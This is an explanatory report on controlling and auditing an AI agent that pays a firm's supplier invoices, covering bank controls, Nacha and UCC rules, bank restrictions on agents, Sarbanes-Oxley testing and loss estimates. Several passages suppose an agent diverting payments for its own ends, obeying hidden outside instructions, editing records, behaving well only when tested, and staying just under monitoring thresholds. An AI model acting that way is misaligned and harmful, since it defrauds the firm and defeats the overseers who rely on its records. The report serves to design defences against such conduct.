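Bangladesh Bank kept its reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. Hackers broke into its computers with deceptive emails and sent "fraudulently authenticated" messages to the New York Fed, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged*. The Fed called the instructions "fully authenticated", Fortune reported in *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). Both descriptions are accurate because the thieves used the bank's real credentials.

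Bangladesh Bank described the theft in detail in its *Complaint* (2019) against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received most of the money. These are one side's allegations, and RCBC called the suit baseless, according to The Express Tribune (2019). According to the complaint, the hackers began on Thursday, February 4, after Bangladesh Bank had closed for its Friday and Saturday weekend. They sent 36 orders, and the Fed rejected 35 because they didn't name an intermediary bank. Within hours, the hackers had corrected and resent 34.

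That left 35 properly formatted orders worth $951 million. The table shows what happened to them.

| Check | Amount | What happened | Luck or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed's sanctions screen and staff review | $850 million | Software flagged several orders in a batch of 30, and staff held the whole batch | A lucky match, followed by good judgment |
| Queries from Deutsche Bank and Sri Lanka's Pan Asia Bank | $20 million | Staff noticed that the payee's name said "Fundation", and Pan Asia returned the money | Alert staff, helped by the thieves' typing error |
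| RCBC's hold on the receiving accounts | $81 million, part of which had already moved | An employee reported large transfers into unused accounts, but senior managers lifted the hold after about 45 minutes | A sound check that managers allegedly overrode |

The lucky match was the word "Jupiter", which was part of the address of the Philippine bank branch and also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions, according to BusinessLIVE's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016). The Fed screens payments to avoid sending money to sanctioned parties. It explained in a letter, quoted in The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, that this screening was not designed to protect customers from unauthorized transfers. But the alerts came close together, and the employees who reviewed them became suspicious and asked Bangladesh Bank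 what the payments were for.

The Fed had already paid the other five orders. Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, quotes a source close to Bangladesh Bank who thought the four payments to the Philippines should have raised questions. They went to individuals, which was rare for a central bank, and the same names appeared on some of the orders the Fed held. But a bank in New York couldn't easily check the payments' stated purposes, which according to the complaint included engineering fees for a power plant and a bridge construction project.

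Warnings also failed to reach people in time. The Fed sends the customer a notice after each payment, but the hackers' software had disabled the printer that Bangladesh Bank used for its SWIFT records. On Saturday, the bank's officials phoned a number on the Fed's website but couldn't reach anyone, according to Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*. They sent four emails and a fax, then stop-payment messages over SWIFT on Monday. According to the complaint, almost $45 million stayed in two of the RCBC accounts until Tuesday, so a freeze over the weekend could have saved more than half of the stolen money.

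Bangladesh Bank had recovered only $15 million by February 2019. In September 2025, a Dhaka court ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC (*Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC*, 2025). Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit in New York was still pending in April 2026, when Masley (2026) ruled on whether to seal some documents in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*.

The thieves were outsiders, and no AI agent took part. But if an agent with a valid bank login sent money to the wrong place, whatever the cause, the payment would look much the same to the bank.

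### What a bank can check for a business

Banks offer business customers several controls that don't depend on the firm's own software. Each control uses some information that an agent inside the firm normally couldn't alter, and the table shows what it is.

| Tool | How it works | What the agent can't alter | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive pay | The firm sends the bank a list of checks it has written, and the bank holds any check that doesn't match | The check that someone presents for payment | A bad payment that is on the list |
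| Payee name check | The bank compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account | The receiving bank's record of who owns the account | A false bill from the real supplier |
| Call-back | A bank employee phones a named person to confirm a payment | The phone number in the bank's files | A payment that the person wrongly believes is genuine |
| Account limit | The bank refuses payments above a set amount per transfer or per day | The bank's own limit and running total | Bad payments below the limit |
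| Release by a second user | The bank waits for approval from another login | The second person's login or device | A bad payment that both users accept |
| Anomaly monitoring | Software compares each payment with past activity | The history of the accounts that send and receive the money | Bad payments that look routine |

The firm can undo most of this protection through careless setup. If the agent uploads the positive pay list, it can add a false check and the bank will pay it. If the agent has an administrator's login at the bank, it may be able to raise the limit or create a second user. A call-back doesn't help if the agent answers the phone. Banks have the same problem with incoming calls. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that some customers' agents have phoned call centers. Employees should therefore control the account settings and contact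 details at the bank, and bank alerts should go to a mailbox that the agent can't read or edit.

A firm can also use the bank's records to check account numbers, because an ordinary reconciliation may match only amounts. The example firm has two new suppliers and three changes of bank details on an average working day, so it should pay about 25 unfamiliar account numbers a week. An employee could download a list of first-time payees directly from the bank and compare it with the accounts that staff had confirmed by phone. If the bank listed 27 accounts and staff had confirmed only 25, two payments would need investigation. This check would find a diverted payment only after the money had left, but probably well before the real supplier complained.

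None of these tools can show that a payment had a proper purpose. If a real supplier bills the example firm for chairs that never arrived, the payee, account number and amount all look ordinary, and the bank has no receiving report to compare them with. The bank would also have little reason to question a duplicate payment, because firms often pay the same supplier the same amount twice.

### Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules

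Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the network that carries most US payroll deposits and many payments to suppliers. New rules that took effect in 2026 require banks and businesses to have procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that are unauthorized or made under "false pretenses". An unauthorized payment could be a transfer by someone who has taken over the firm's login. A payment is made under false pretenses when someone lies about their identity, their authority to act for someone else or who owns the receiving account.

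The rules took effect on March 20 for all banks that send ACH payments and for the largest businesses and receiving banks, and in June for everyone else except consumers. The example firm makes far fewer than the 6 million payments a year that would have put it in the first group, so it had to comply by June 22. It needs its own procedure even if its bank has one, and must review that procedure at least once a year.

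The change is larger for receiving banks. American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026* describes their role as traditionally passive. These banks can see things the sender can't, such as whether an account is new or dormant, or whether a consumer's account is suddenly receiving corporate payments. A receiving bank that becomes suspicious can delay access to the money or return it. The four accounts in the Philippines would have stood out because they had been inactive for almost nine months before millions of dollars arrived, but Nacha's rules don't cover international SWIFT transfers like those.

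The rules leave several gaps for a firm that uses an agent:

- **Timing.** Nobody has to check a payment before processing it, so the monitoring can be entirely detective.
- **Scope.** A forged change of bank details counts as false pretenses, but a bill for fake or nonexistent goods does not. A duplicate payment by a faulty agent is also unlikely to qualify. An agent that diverts money for its own ends is harder to classify, because it has permission to send payments and may not have lied to anyone.
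- **Reliance.** The sending bank can take the firm's own monitoring into account if the basis for doing so is clear and reasonable. If the firm has given that monitoring to the same agent that makes the payments, the bank may be relying on the party it should be checking.

Nacha also states that the rules do not change who bears a loss. That depends on other law.

### Who bears the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code is the main US law for business payment orders and all wire transfers, and every state has adopted it in nearly identical form. Under its central rule, summarized in a legal alert on Mondaq, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a device. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment, even if nobody at the firm authorized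 it.

Article 4A has an exception for a customer that can prove the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through systems or information the customer controlled. This is unlikely to help a firm that gave its agent a bank login. A court could also decide that the firm had authorized the agent's payments, in which case the exception would not apply. Either way, the firm would initially bear the loss and have to seek the money from the recipient, the agent's vendor or an insurer.

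The bank is more likely to be liable for a fraudulent payment if its security procedure was weak or it did not follow the agreed terms. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled against a bank whose software had scored fraudulent payments from Patco Construction's account as high risk, because the bank had not acted on the scores and its procedure was otherwise weak. Two years later, another appeals court left a $440,000 loss with Choice Escrow, a title company that had declined its bank's offer to require two users for each wire.

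Written instructions to the bank can also affect who bears a loss. Suppose the example firm and its bank agreed in writing that the agent's login could send no more than $250,000 a day. If a hijacked agent sent $400,000 and the bank paid it all, the firm could argue that the bank should bear the $150,000 above the limit. If the cap existed only in the firm's own software, the bank would not have violated any instruction by paying. A firm should therefore record its most important limits with the bank as well as enforce them itself.

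Britain's default rule is more favorable to customers. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank normally has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorize, and a record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove authorization. But a bank and a business customer can agree to set aside the rules on proof and on the customer's share of the loss, unless the business is among the smallest. British rules for reimbursing people who are tricked into sending money also exclude larger firms. Depending on its contract, a British company the size of the example firm could therefore be in much the same position as an American one.

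### Banks' restrictions on AI agents in 2026

US banks began tightening access for AI agents in October 2026, several weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can carry out tasks for its users. Some customers had given agents their banking passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that when they do, the bank can't tell the agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and there is no separate record of what it did.

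The table combines that account with reports from IBTimes UK.

| Institution | Response | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents from logging in as the customer; terms for January 2027 treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own | Read-only data through approved services |
| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only access |
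| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | Plans connections that can read data but not move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Not reported |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to consumer deposits | Working on ways for a person to authorize money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | No general block, but new terms from November 24 put the risk on the customer | Agents at the customer's own risk |

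Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank also reserves the right to block particular tools. These terms make it harder for the customer to recover money from the bank after a bad payment, but don't stop the payment itself.

There is little evidence of harm so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* relays reports that some agents seemed to act independently of their users, but those reports do not establish widespread unauthorized transfers or losses. A source familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its systems, and Schwab was blocking only 10 to 20 attempts a week.

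Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's spare cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% into an alternative that pays at least 3.3%. On $10,000, the household would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10, and the bank would lose a cheap source of money for its loans. One estimate in the National Law Review article puts the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The security concerns may still be valid, but this commercial motive is a reason to be skeptical of a permanent block on all agent transactions.

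### Consumer accounts and business accounts

Most of this dispute concerns personal accounts. Federal law gives consumers more protection against unauthorized transfers than Article 4A gives businesses, but the Mondaq alert says that a transfer is presumed authorized if the consumer gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. The alert may be too confident in treating the question between customer and bank as largely settled, since National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarification.

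A company like the example firm usually pays suppliers through a business banking service, under a treasury management agreement that sets out the company's users, limits and security procedure. The October measures are not evidence that banks will refuse to connect a company's own payables agent to such a service. But National Law Review's article advises banks to consider adding terms on AI agents to treasury agreements too, so a firm should read its agreement before connecting one. If the agreement forbids shared logins, an agent using the controller's password could breach it and confuse the firm's records.

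### The case for supporting authorized agents

The investor David Sacks argues that most of the reported activity was customers sharing their credentials, not cyberattacks, and that banks should support agents that customers direct. Blaze Media (2026) quotes his example of Muse users, who can connect to American Express and grant, limit and revoke access. Sacks considers read-only access a sensible interim step but puts full access through a customer's own login in a separate category of risk.

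A good security argument supports his position. If banks block every agent, some customers will keep sharing passwords and try to make the agent look human. A bank that issues the agent its own credential can give it a lower limit, log its actions separately and cancel its access without locking out the customer. Banks already offer similar controls for people. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* describes tools that let a customer limit what some authorized representatives can see and do.

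Official access also has drawbacks. A bank would have to verify which agent was connecting, and a credential that permits payments would be valuable to thieves. Read-only access avoids much of that risk but wouldn't let the agent pay an invoice. The rules for consumer accounts are also unsettled, because a court has blocked enforcement of the 2024 federal rule on sharing financial data, and the regulator is rewriting it.

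Business accounts are an easier place to start, because banks already let companies set up separate users with different permissions. The example firm could ask for a user that can pay no more than $5,000 at a time and $250,000 a day, and that cannot change settings or approve its own exceptions. It could also give the agent a separate account with no overdraft and only enough money for a few days. Before the agent makes its first payment, the firm should find out whom to call to shut off that user at night or on a weekend, and test the call.

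## Auditing an agent's payments under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires the auditors of many US public companies to examine the company's internal financial controls every year and publish an opinion on whether they work. Auditors' methods for testing controls are designed for controls carried out either by a person or by software that works the same way every time. An agent that pays invoices does not fit either description well.

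### What sections 302 and 404 require

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report and accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. They must also tell the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious control weaknesses and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. An agent is neither a manager nor an employee, so officers could argue that this fraud clause doesn't cover money an agent diverted for its own ends, but they would still have to report a serious weakness that allowed the diversion. The company must also disclose changes that materially affect its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), which could include replacing payables clerks with an agent.

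Section 404(a) requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) every year, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion. The auditor's opinion is currently mandatory for companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. Some recently listed and low-revenue companies are exempt.

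In May 2026, the SEC proposed raising that threshold to $2 billion and exempting every company for its first five years on the market. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports the agency's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would fall outside the requirement, although they make up only 6.5% of total public float. If the example firm were listed with a public float of $600 million, it would need an auditor's opinion on its controls today but not under the proposal, which the SEC had not adopted as of October 2026. Management would still have to assess the controls itself.

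Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant the existing exemption for new companies to be temporary, and the proposal would make exemption the norm. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) reports that an advisory committee to the center also considers the $2 billion threshold too broad. The center represents audit firms, which earn fees from this work. But for a company that has just handed its payments to an agent, the auditor may be the only outsider who tests the controls in detail.

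Even a full audit is not designed to catch every diversion. ICFR covers unauthorized use of the company's assets only if it could have a material effect on the accounts, meaning one large enough to matter to readers. If the example firm pays a false $4,000 bill for chairs and records it as an office expense, the accounts describe the payment wrongly but still show the correct cash and profit, because the money has gone.

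### Choosing the control to test

The PCAOB tells auditors to start with the financial statements and work down to the controls that matter most. They can skip testing a control if its failure couldn't lead to a material misstatement. The example firm's agent pays $48 million a year, more than the firm's pre-tax income, so an auditor would probably test the controls over those payments.

The auditor's tests depend on how the firm built the system. If the agent performs the three-way match and then pays, the agent's judgment is the control. If fixed code performs the match, using records the agent can't edit, before releasing the money, the auditor can test the code instead. Auditors don't have to test redundant controls, so fixed code could make the payments safer and the audit cheaper.

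The firm also needs to name an owner for the control, such as the payables manager. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors test whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". The standard doesn't mention AI agents, but auditors could sensibly apply it by testing the agent's permissions and accuracy, then checking whether the manager understands the agent well enough to notice a problem and has the power to stop it.

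### From walkthrough to operating test

An audit of the control over the chair order would have three stages.

1. **Walkthrough.** The auditor follows one transaction from the purchase order to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks employees what they do and why. An agent can answer such questions too, but its answer may not describe how it actually behaves. The PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest kind of test and doesn't accept it as sufficient on its own. The auditor could instead give a copy of the agent the same invoice with a missing receiving report, and repeat the test 20 times to see whether the result changes.
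2. **Design.** The auditor asks whether the control would prevent or detect a material misstatement if it worked as intended. If the agent can edit receiving reports, it can make any invoice match. That is a design deficiency even if the agent has never misused the permission.
3. **Operation.** The auditor checks whether the control worked in practice. For a clerk, this usually means selecting past payments, inspecting the paperwork and redoing the match, which the PCAOB calls re-performance and ranks as the strongest kind of test.

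An auditor can re-perform a control only if the firm has kept the right records. The table lists the records needed for each of the agent's payments.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Invoice, purchase order and receiving report, as they stood when the agent paid | To redo the match without relying on the agent's summary |
| Prompt, settings and any notes the agent carried over from earlier tasks | To see what instructions the agent had that day |
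| Exact model version | To tell which payments came before and after an update |
| Log of the tools the agent used | To see what it looked up or changed before paying |
| Exceptions and approvals, with names and times | To confirm that the right person made the decision |
| Payment instruction and the bank's confirmation | To confirm where the money went |

The auditor should redo the match independently rather than run the agent again. A second run might repeat the first one's mistake, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made the payment.

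A control that works can still fail the audit if records are missing. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, auditors should ordinarily count a selected item they can't test as a deviation, meaning a case in which the control did not work. Suppose the example firm deleted its agent's logs and stored documents after 90 days. If the auditor selected 60 payments at year-end, spread across the whole year, about 45 would have no records. Unless the auditor found other evidence for those payments, the control would fail even if the agent had paid every invoice correctly.

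### Testing once or testing a sample

Auditors can test some automated controls much less often than manual ones. Under a strategy the PCAOB calls benchmarking, the auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor can rely on that result after verifying that the control hasn't changed, as long as the firm's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The PCAOB sets no fixed period for repeating the baseline test. Protiviti, a consultancy, says three years is generally considered appropriate, with an earlier test after any significant configuration change.

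The strategy suits a three-way match in fixed code, just as it would suit the rules of a payables bot. The auditor could test one matching invoice and one invoice with each kind of mismatch, such as a wrong price or a short delivery.

An agent is a poor candidate for benchmarking. The PCAOB allows benchmarking for "entirely automated" controls because people's lapses don't affect them, but an agent can make mistakes too. It also considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the customer can't modify, because the program is unlikely to change. An agent's vendor, however, may update the model without notice. An auditor should therefore sample the agent's decisions as if a person had made them, though the standard doesn't explicitly require this.

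### When the vendor updates the model

Suppose the vendor replaces the example firm's model on August 1. Tests of payments from January to July would provide little evidence about the new version. The auditor's opinion on ICFR concerns the last day of the fiscal year, so the auditor can focus on the new version if it has run long enough to test. But auditors also use controls to decide how much other checking the accounts need, which requires evidence from the whole period in which they rely on the control. The auditor might therefore sample 60 payments made by each version, doubling the work.

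An update late in the year is harder to handle. If the new model arrived on December 15, it would make only about 2,300 payments before the year ended. The PCAOB sets no minimum period, and an auditor might reasonably decide that two weeks were not enough. Auditors also often test controls in the fall and then check for changes up to year-end, so an update in November could invalidate tests they had already finished. The example firm should ask its vendor for a fixed model version from October to December and agree on how to handle an urgent security fix.

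If the vendor runs the whole payables service, the example firm's auditor can use a report by the vendor's own auditor. The report must cover whether controls operated effectively, not just describe them. The firm's auditor also has to consider which months the report covers and whether anything has changed since. The report might show that the vendor restricts access to its systems without showing that the model matches invoices accurately. In that case, the firm could check accuracy by redoing a selection of the vendor's matches itself, which the PCAOB accepts as a source of evidence.

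### What a sample of 60 can miss

Suppose 400 of the 48,000 invoices the agent paid last year were false. If the auditor selects 60 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one false invoice is 1 − (1 − 400/48,000)⁶⁰, or about 39%. The auditor would need a sample of about 360 for a 95% chance.

The auditor also has to recognize the false invoice. If the auditor spots only half of the false invoices in the sample, the chance of finding one falls to about 22%. AS 2315 warns that auditors can miss a misstatement even if they examine every item. Forgeries have become more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a PCAOB board member's speech from fall 2025, quotes an executive at the software company SAP Concur who tells customers not to trust their eyes when they look at AI-generated receipts.

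The auditor could examine a false invoice and correctly record no deviation. If a dishonest supplier provided the information behind all three documents, as in the false chair order, the auditor would repeat the match and get the same result as the agent.

Finding one false invoice would not necessarily make the control fail. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor will tolerate a deviation rate of up to 5%. A sample of 60 with no deviations is good enough, and a sample with two or more is not. False invoices make up only 0.83% of the agent's payments, well within the 5% limit, and the chance of getting two or more in the sample is about 9%. However, the standard calls for a broader inquiry when a deviation turns out to be deliberate, so a single false invoice could still expose the scheme.

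An agent that doesn't check anything can also pass a test based on a random sample. If suppliers bill correctly 98% of the time and the agent approves every invoice, a random sample of 60 payments would contain no errors about 30% of the time. The auditor might notice from the log that the agent never opened the receiving reports. A better test would select invoices that had discrepancies, or run invoices with known errors through a copy of the agent.

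Random sampling has one advantage if an agent has an aim of its own. The auditor chooses from past payments, so the agent can't know in advance which ones will be examined and behave well only on those, as it might in a test it recognized. This advantage disappears if the agent can edit the records afterward.

### Testing every payment

Software can compare all 48,000 payments with the firm's other records and look for duplicate invoices, bank accounts that staff never confirmed, purchase orders created after the invoice arrived, and clusters of bills just under $5,000. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) says that auditors sometimes analyze every transaction in an account, but the main uses it lists are revenue, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments, not payments to suppliers.

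The table compares the two approaches for the example firm. It is based on the assumptions that the software flags 75% of the false invoices and 2% of the genuine ones (both rates are invented) and that each item takes 15 minutes to investigate.

| | Random sample of 360 | Software test of all 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Items to investigate | 360 | 1,252 |
| False invoices among them | About 3 | 300 |
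| Time | 90 hours | 313 hours |

The full test takes more than three times as long but finds 100 times as many false invoices. Its advantage depends on the 75% rate, though. The software might flag none of the false invoices if they have matching documents and come from a real supplier with a confirmed account. An agent that knew the rules could also avoid triggering them, so the firm should prevent it from accessing the rules and their results.

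Testing every payment doesn't replace testing the control. The PCAOB says auditors can't conclude that a control works just because they found no misstatements. The suppliers may simply have billed correctly that year.

### Judging the severity of a problem

Once the auditor finds a problem, the PCAOB's definitions determine how serious it is:

- A **deficiency** exists when a control's design or operation doesn't allow management or employees to prevent or detect misstatements in time.
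- A **significant deficiency** is important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting, but less severe than a material weakness.
- A **material weakness** creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

The severity of a control problem depends on what could go wrong, even if nothing has. Suppose the auditor discovers that the example firm's agent can edit the vendor master file but never has. If employees check first-time payees against confirmed accounts every week, using records that come directly from the bank, the problem might be only a deficiency. Without that check, it could be a significant deficiency. If the agent can also raise its own spending limits and post manual entries, and nobody independently reconciles the bank account, the auditor would have a strong case for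 a material weakness. Two auditors could disagree about these judgments.

A single material weakness means ICFR is not effective, and the auditor has to say so publicly. But if a firm finds the weakness in May and removes the agent's extra permissions in June, the auditor can still give a clean opinion at year-end, provided the new controls work through the fall.

The PCAOB also treats any fraud by senior management as an indicator of a material weakness, even if the amount is immaterial. An agent with executive authority isn't management under this wording. An auditor who discovered that such an agent had diverted $10,000 would therefore have to base any finding of a material weakness on the controls the agent bypassed.

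### Guidance from 2024 to 2026

Recent audit guidance on AI mainly covers general risks and auditors' own use of the technology. It contains little about agents that pay suppliers.

In June 2024, the PCAOB amended its standards on audit evidence and on auditors' responses to risk. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, which includes calendar year 2026. They cover the use of software to analyze electronic records and, according to the SEC notice, don't address specific matters relating to AI. They still affect agents, because one change requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them. This could include a supplier's invoice that an agent received and stored.

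A month later, the PCAOB's staff published interviews with audit firms and companies in its non-binding *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024). Audit firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research, and some companies used it to help prepare account reconciliations. Companies said that inconsistent output raised doubts about whether anyone could audit it. Some audit firms warned that companies' use of AI could worsen problems with segregation of duties. In August, the Center for Audit Quality (2024) suggested that audit committees ask who oversees generative AI and whether the company tracks its use, including by outside service providers.

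Regulators became more direct in 2025, but mostly in speeches, and none of the remarks described here is binding. The PCAOB board member who described the fake receipts said the regulator should not "wait and see". At a conference that December, SEC staff told companies to focus on how they govern AI, according to McGowan (2025), in *Audit Insider*. Speakers also reminded auditors to understand and document a model's design and to maintain human oversight of controls that use AI. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* reports that the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said at the same event that AI could make it easier to test whole populations of transactions, but warned against trusting agents' output too much.

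In 2026, COSO's guidance on generative AI gave companies more detail on controls. KPMG's *COSO releases roadmap on internal control over generative AI* (2026) explains how to use the guidance with the firm's guide, *AI and automation in financial reporting*. Both are voluntary, as is the AI auditing framework of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for auditors who work inside companies.

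In letters to the PCAOB in May 2026, auditors asked for regular guidance on AI, and the Texas Society of CPAs proposed a "rapid response" group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). In August, the Center for Audit Quality warned about "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting software and told audit committees to ask where automation might be weakening segregation of duties or making controls easier to override. An agent that makes payments raises similar concerns.

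The binding standards still contain no requirements specific to such agents, so auditors have to apply the general rules for controls. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reports that the PCAOB is setting up a formal process for consulting on new audit questions about AI. Without waiting for an answer, the example firm should agree with its auditor on which control the auditor will test, which records to keep and what will happen if the model changes. They should settle this before the agent makes the year's first payment.

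## How much loss adequate controls allow

A company can have adequate controls, pass its audit and still lose money because its agent pays the wrong people. US law and auditing standards both require reasonable assurance, and auditors concentrate on problems large enough to be material. Neither reasonable assurance nor materiality sets an amount that a firm may lose. To estimate how much it could lose, a firm has to look at how much its agent can pay and how long a bad payment could go unnoticed.

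### Reasonable assurance in law and in auditing

The legal duty comes from section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, reprinted in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports*. Companies with registered securities must have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization. The controls must also restrict access to the company's assets and compare the books with them at reasonable intervals. The statute defines reasonable assurance as the degree that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". It sets no minimum amount, so the duty covers even a false $4,000 bill.

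The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Auditors seek this assurance only about material misstatements and material weaknesses. The SEC's definition of ICFR, in *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, has a similar limit. If the example firm were listed, its auditor could reasonably ignore a weakness that could never cost more than $100,000. The firm's managers would still have to decide whether a prudent official would fix it.

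A prudent official would consider the cost of a control. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) cites a 1981 speech by Harold Williams, then the agency's chairman, who said that companies ordinarily shouldn't spend thousands of dollars to save hundreds. The SEC adopted the speech as formal policy. A firm can therefore leave a small risk alone because the control would cost too much, but not simply because the loss would be immaterial.

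### Materiality and the 5% rule

A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Accountants often start with a rule of thumb that anything below 5% of pre-tax income is immaterial. The example firm has pre-tax income of $40 million, so its threshold would be $2 million.

Under the bulletin, which gives SEC staff views and is not a binding rule, companies can use a percentage as a first step, but relying on one exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A misstatement below that percentage can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. Companies also have to add misstatements together and consider whether small ones that recur every year have become material in total.

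Suppose the example firm's agent diverted $960,000 over a year and recorded the payments as deposits held by suppliers. The firm would report pre-tax income of $40 million instead of the true $39.04 million. The difference is only 2.4%, but if analysts had expected $39.5 million, the false entries would hide a missed target, which is another of the circumstances the SEC staff list.

Companies also depart from the rule in the other direction. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. These cases may not be typical, because all of them had led to correspondence with the SEC.

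A materiality threshold is designed to protect people who read the accounts, so a manager who treats a $2 million threshold as the amount the firm can afford to lose is misusing it. The threshold is also a poor measure of theft, because if an agent records a $3 million diversion as an expense, the reported profit is still correct.

### A fast diversion

An agent could divert a lot of money in a day or a little every month. The fast case could begin with an outsider's hidden instruction, a serious malfunction or an aim of the agent's own. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

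- A separate system enforces the $250,000 daily cap on all the agent's payments.
- False bank accounts have already found their way onto the vendor master file.
- The agent stops paying real suppliers and uses the whole cap for false invoices, which takes 50 payments of $5,000.
- Payments go out only on working days.
- Staff reconcile the bank account and compare account numbers as well as amounts, so they recognize the bad payments.
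- The firm recovers nothing.

If staff reconcile every morning, they find the first day's payments on the second day and shut off the agent, so the firm loses at most $250,000. If the bank's records arrive late or nobody can shut off the agent until the next day, the loss could reach $500,000. With weekly reconciliation, the agent could divert the full cap on each of five working days, for a total of $1.25 million.

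All of these losses are below the $2 million threshold, so an auditor who considered only their size might accept weekly reconciliation, even though daily reconciliation could save the firm $1 million.

The loss would be smaller if the agent kept paying real suppliers to avoid suspicion, because that would leave an average of $58,000 a day for false payments, or $290,000 over five days. The loss would be larger if the agent could also pay on weekends. An agent that started on a Friday could then send $750,000 before anyone reconciled the account on Monday morning. The thieves who attacked Bangladesh Bank also started just before a weekend.

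The assumption about recovery is slightly pessimistic. In ACFE's study of employee fraud, 15% of victims recovered all their losses and 29% recovered part. A firm that contacts its bank the next morning may do better than these victims, most of whom discovered the fraud months after it began.

### A slow diversion

In the slow case, the agent takes too little each month for anyone to question. Suppose the example firm investigates only when monthly spending on small invoices exceeds the budget by more than 2%. If genuine invoices match the $4 million budget exactly, the agent can add $80,000 of false ones, or 16 payments of $5,000, without triggering an investigation. The daily cap doesn't prevent this, because the false payments average less than $4,000 a working day.

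Over 12 months, the median duration in ACFE's study, the agent would divert $960,000.

That is the loss if detection takes the median time, but the average loss is higher because some frauds last for years. Suppose the firm has the same chance of detecting the diversion at the end of every month. If half of all diversions last more than 12 months, that chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/12), or 5.6%. The average diversion then lasts about 17.8 months and costs about $1.4 million. The chance that a diversion lasts more than 25 months, and so costs more than $2 million, is 0.5^(25/12), or 24%.

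A constant chance of detection is a simplification, but it comes fairly close to the durations that ACFE reports.

| How long the fraud lasted | Constant monthly chance | ACFE's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 29% | 33% |
| 12 months or less | 50% | 56% |
| More than 24 months | 25% | 22% |
| More than 60 months | 3% | 5% |

The calculation slightly understates how often a fraud lasts more than five years. Such frauds are rare, but at $80,000 a month, one that lasted 60 months would cost $4.8 million.

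A loss of $80,000 a month is high compared with human fraud. ACFE puts the median loss at $9,400 a month for all frauds and $6,400 for billing schemes. At the billing-scheme rate, the agent would divert $76,800 in a year and take 26 years to reach $2 million. The $80,000 is therefore the most the agent could take each month without triggering the alarm, not a forecast. A person might steal only enough to pay a debt, or hold back for fear of prison, but neither reason would restrain an agent.

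The alarm could also become weaker over time. If the firm based next year's budget on this year's spending, the new budget would be $4.08 million a month, including the false invoices. An alarm 2% above that would allow total spending of $4.16 million, so the agent could divert about $160,000 a month in the second year. The total diverted would pass $2 million in the 19th month. To prevent this, the firm could build the budget from purchase orders and contracts that people have approved.

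### Which assumptions matter most

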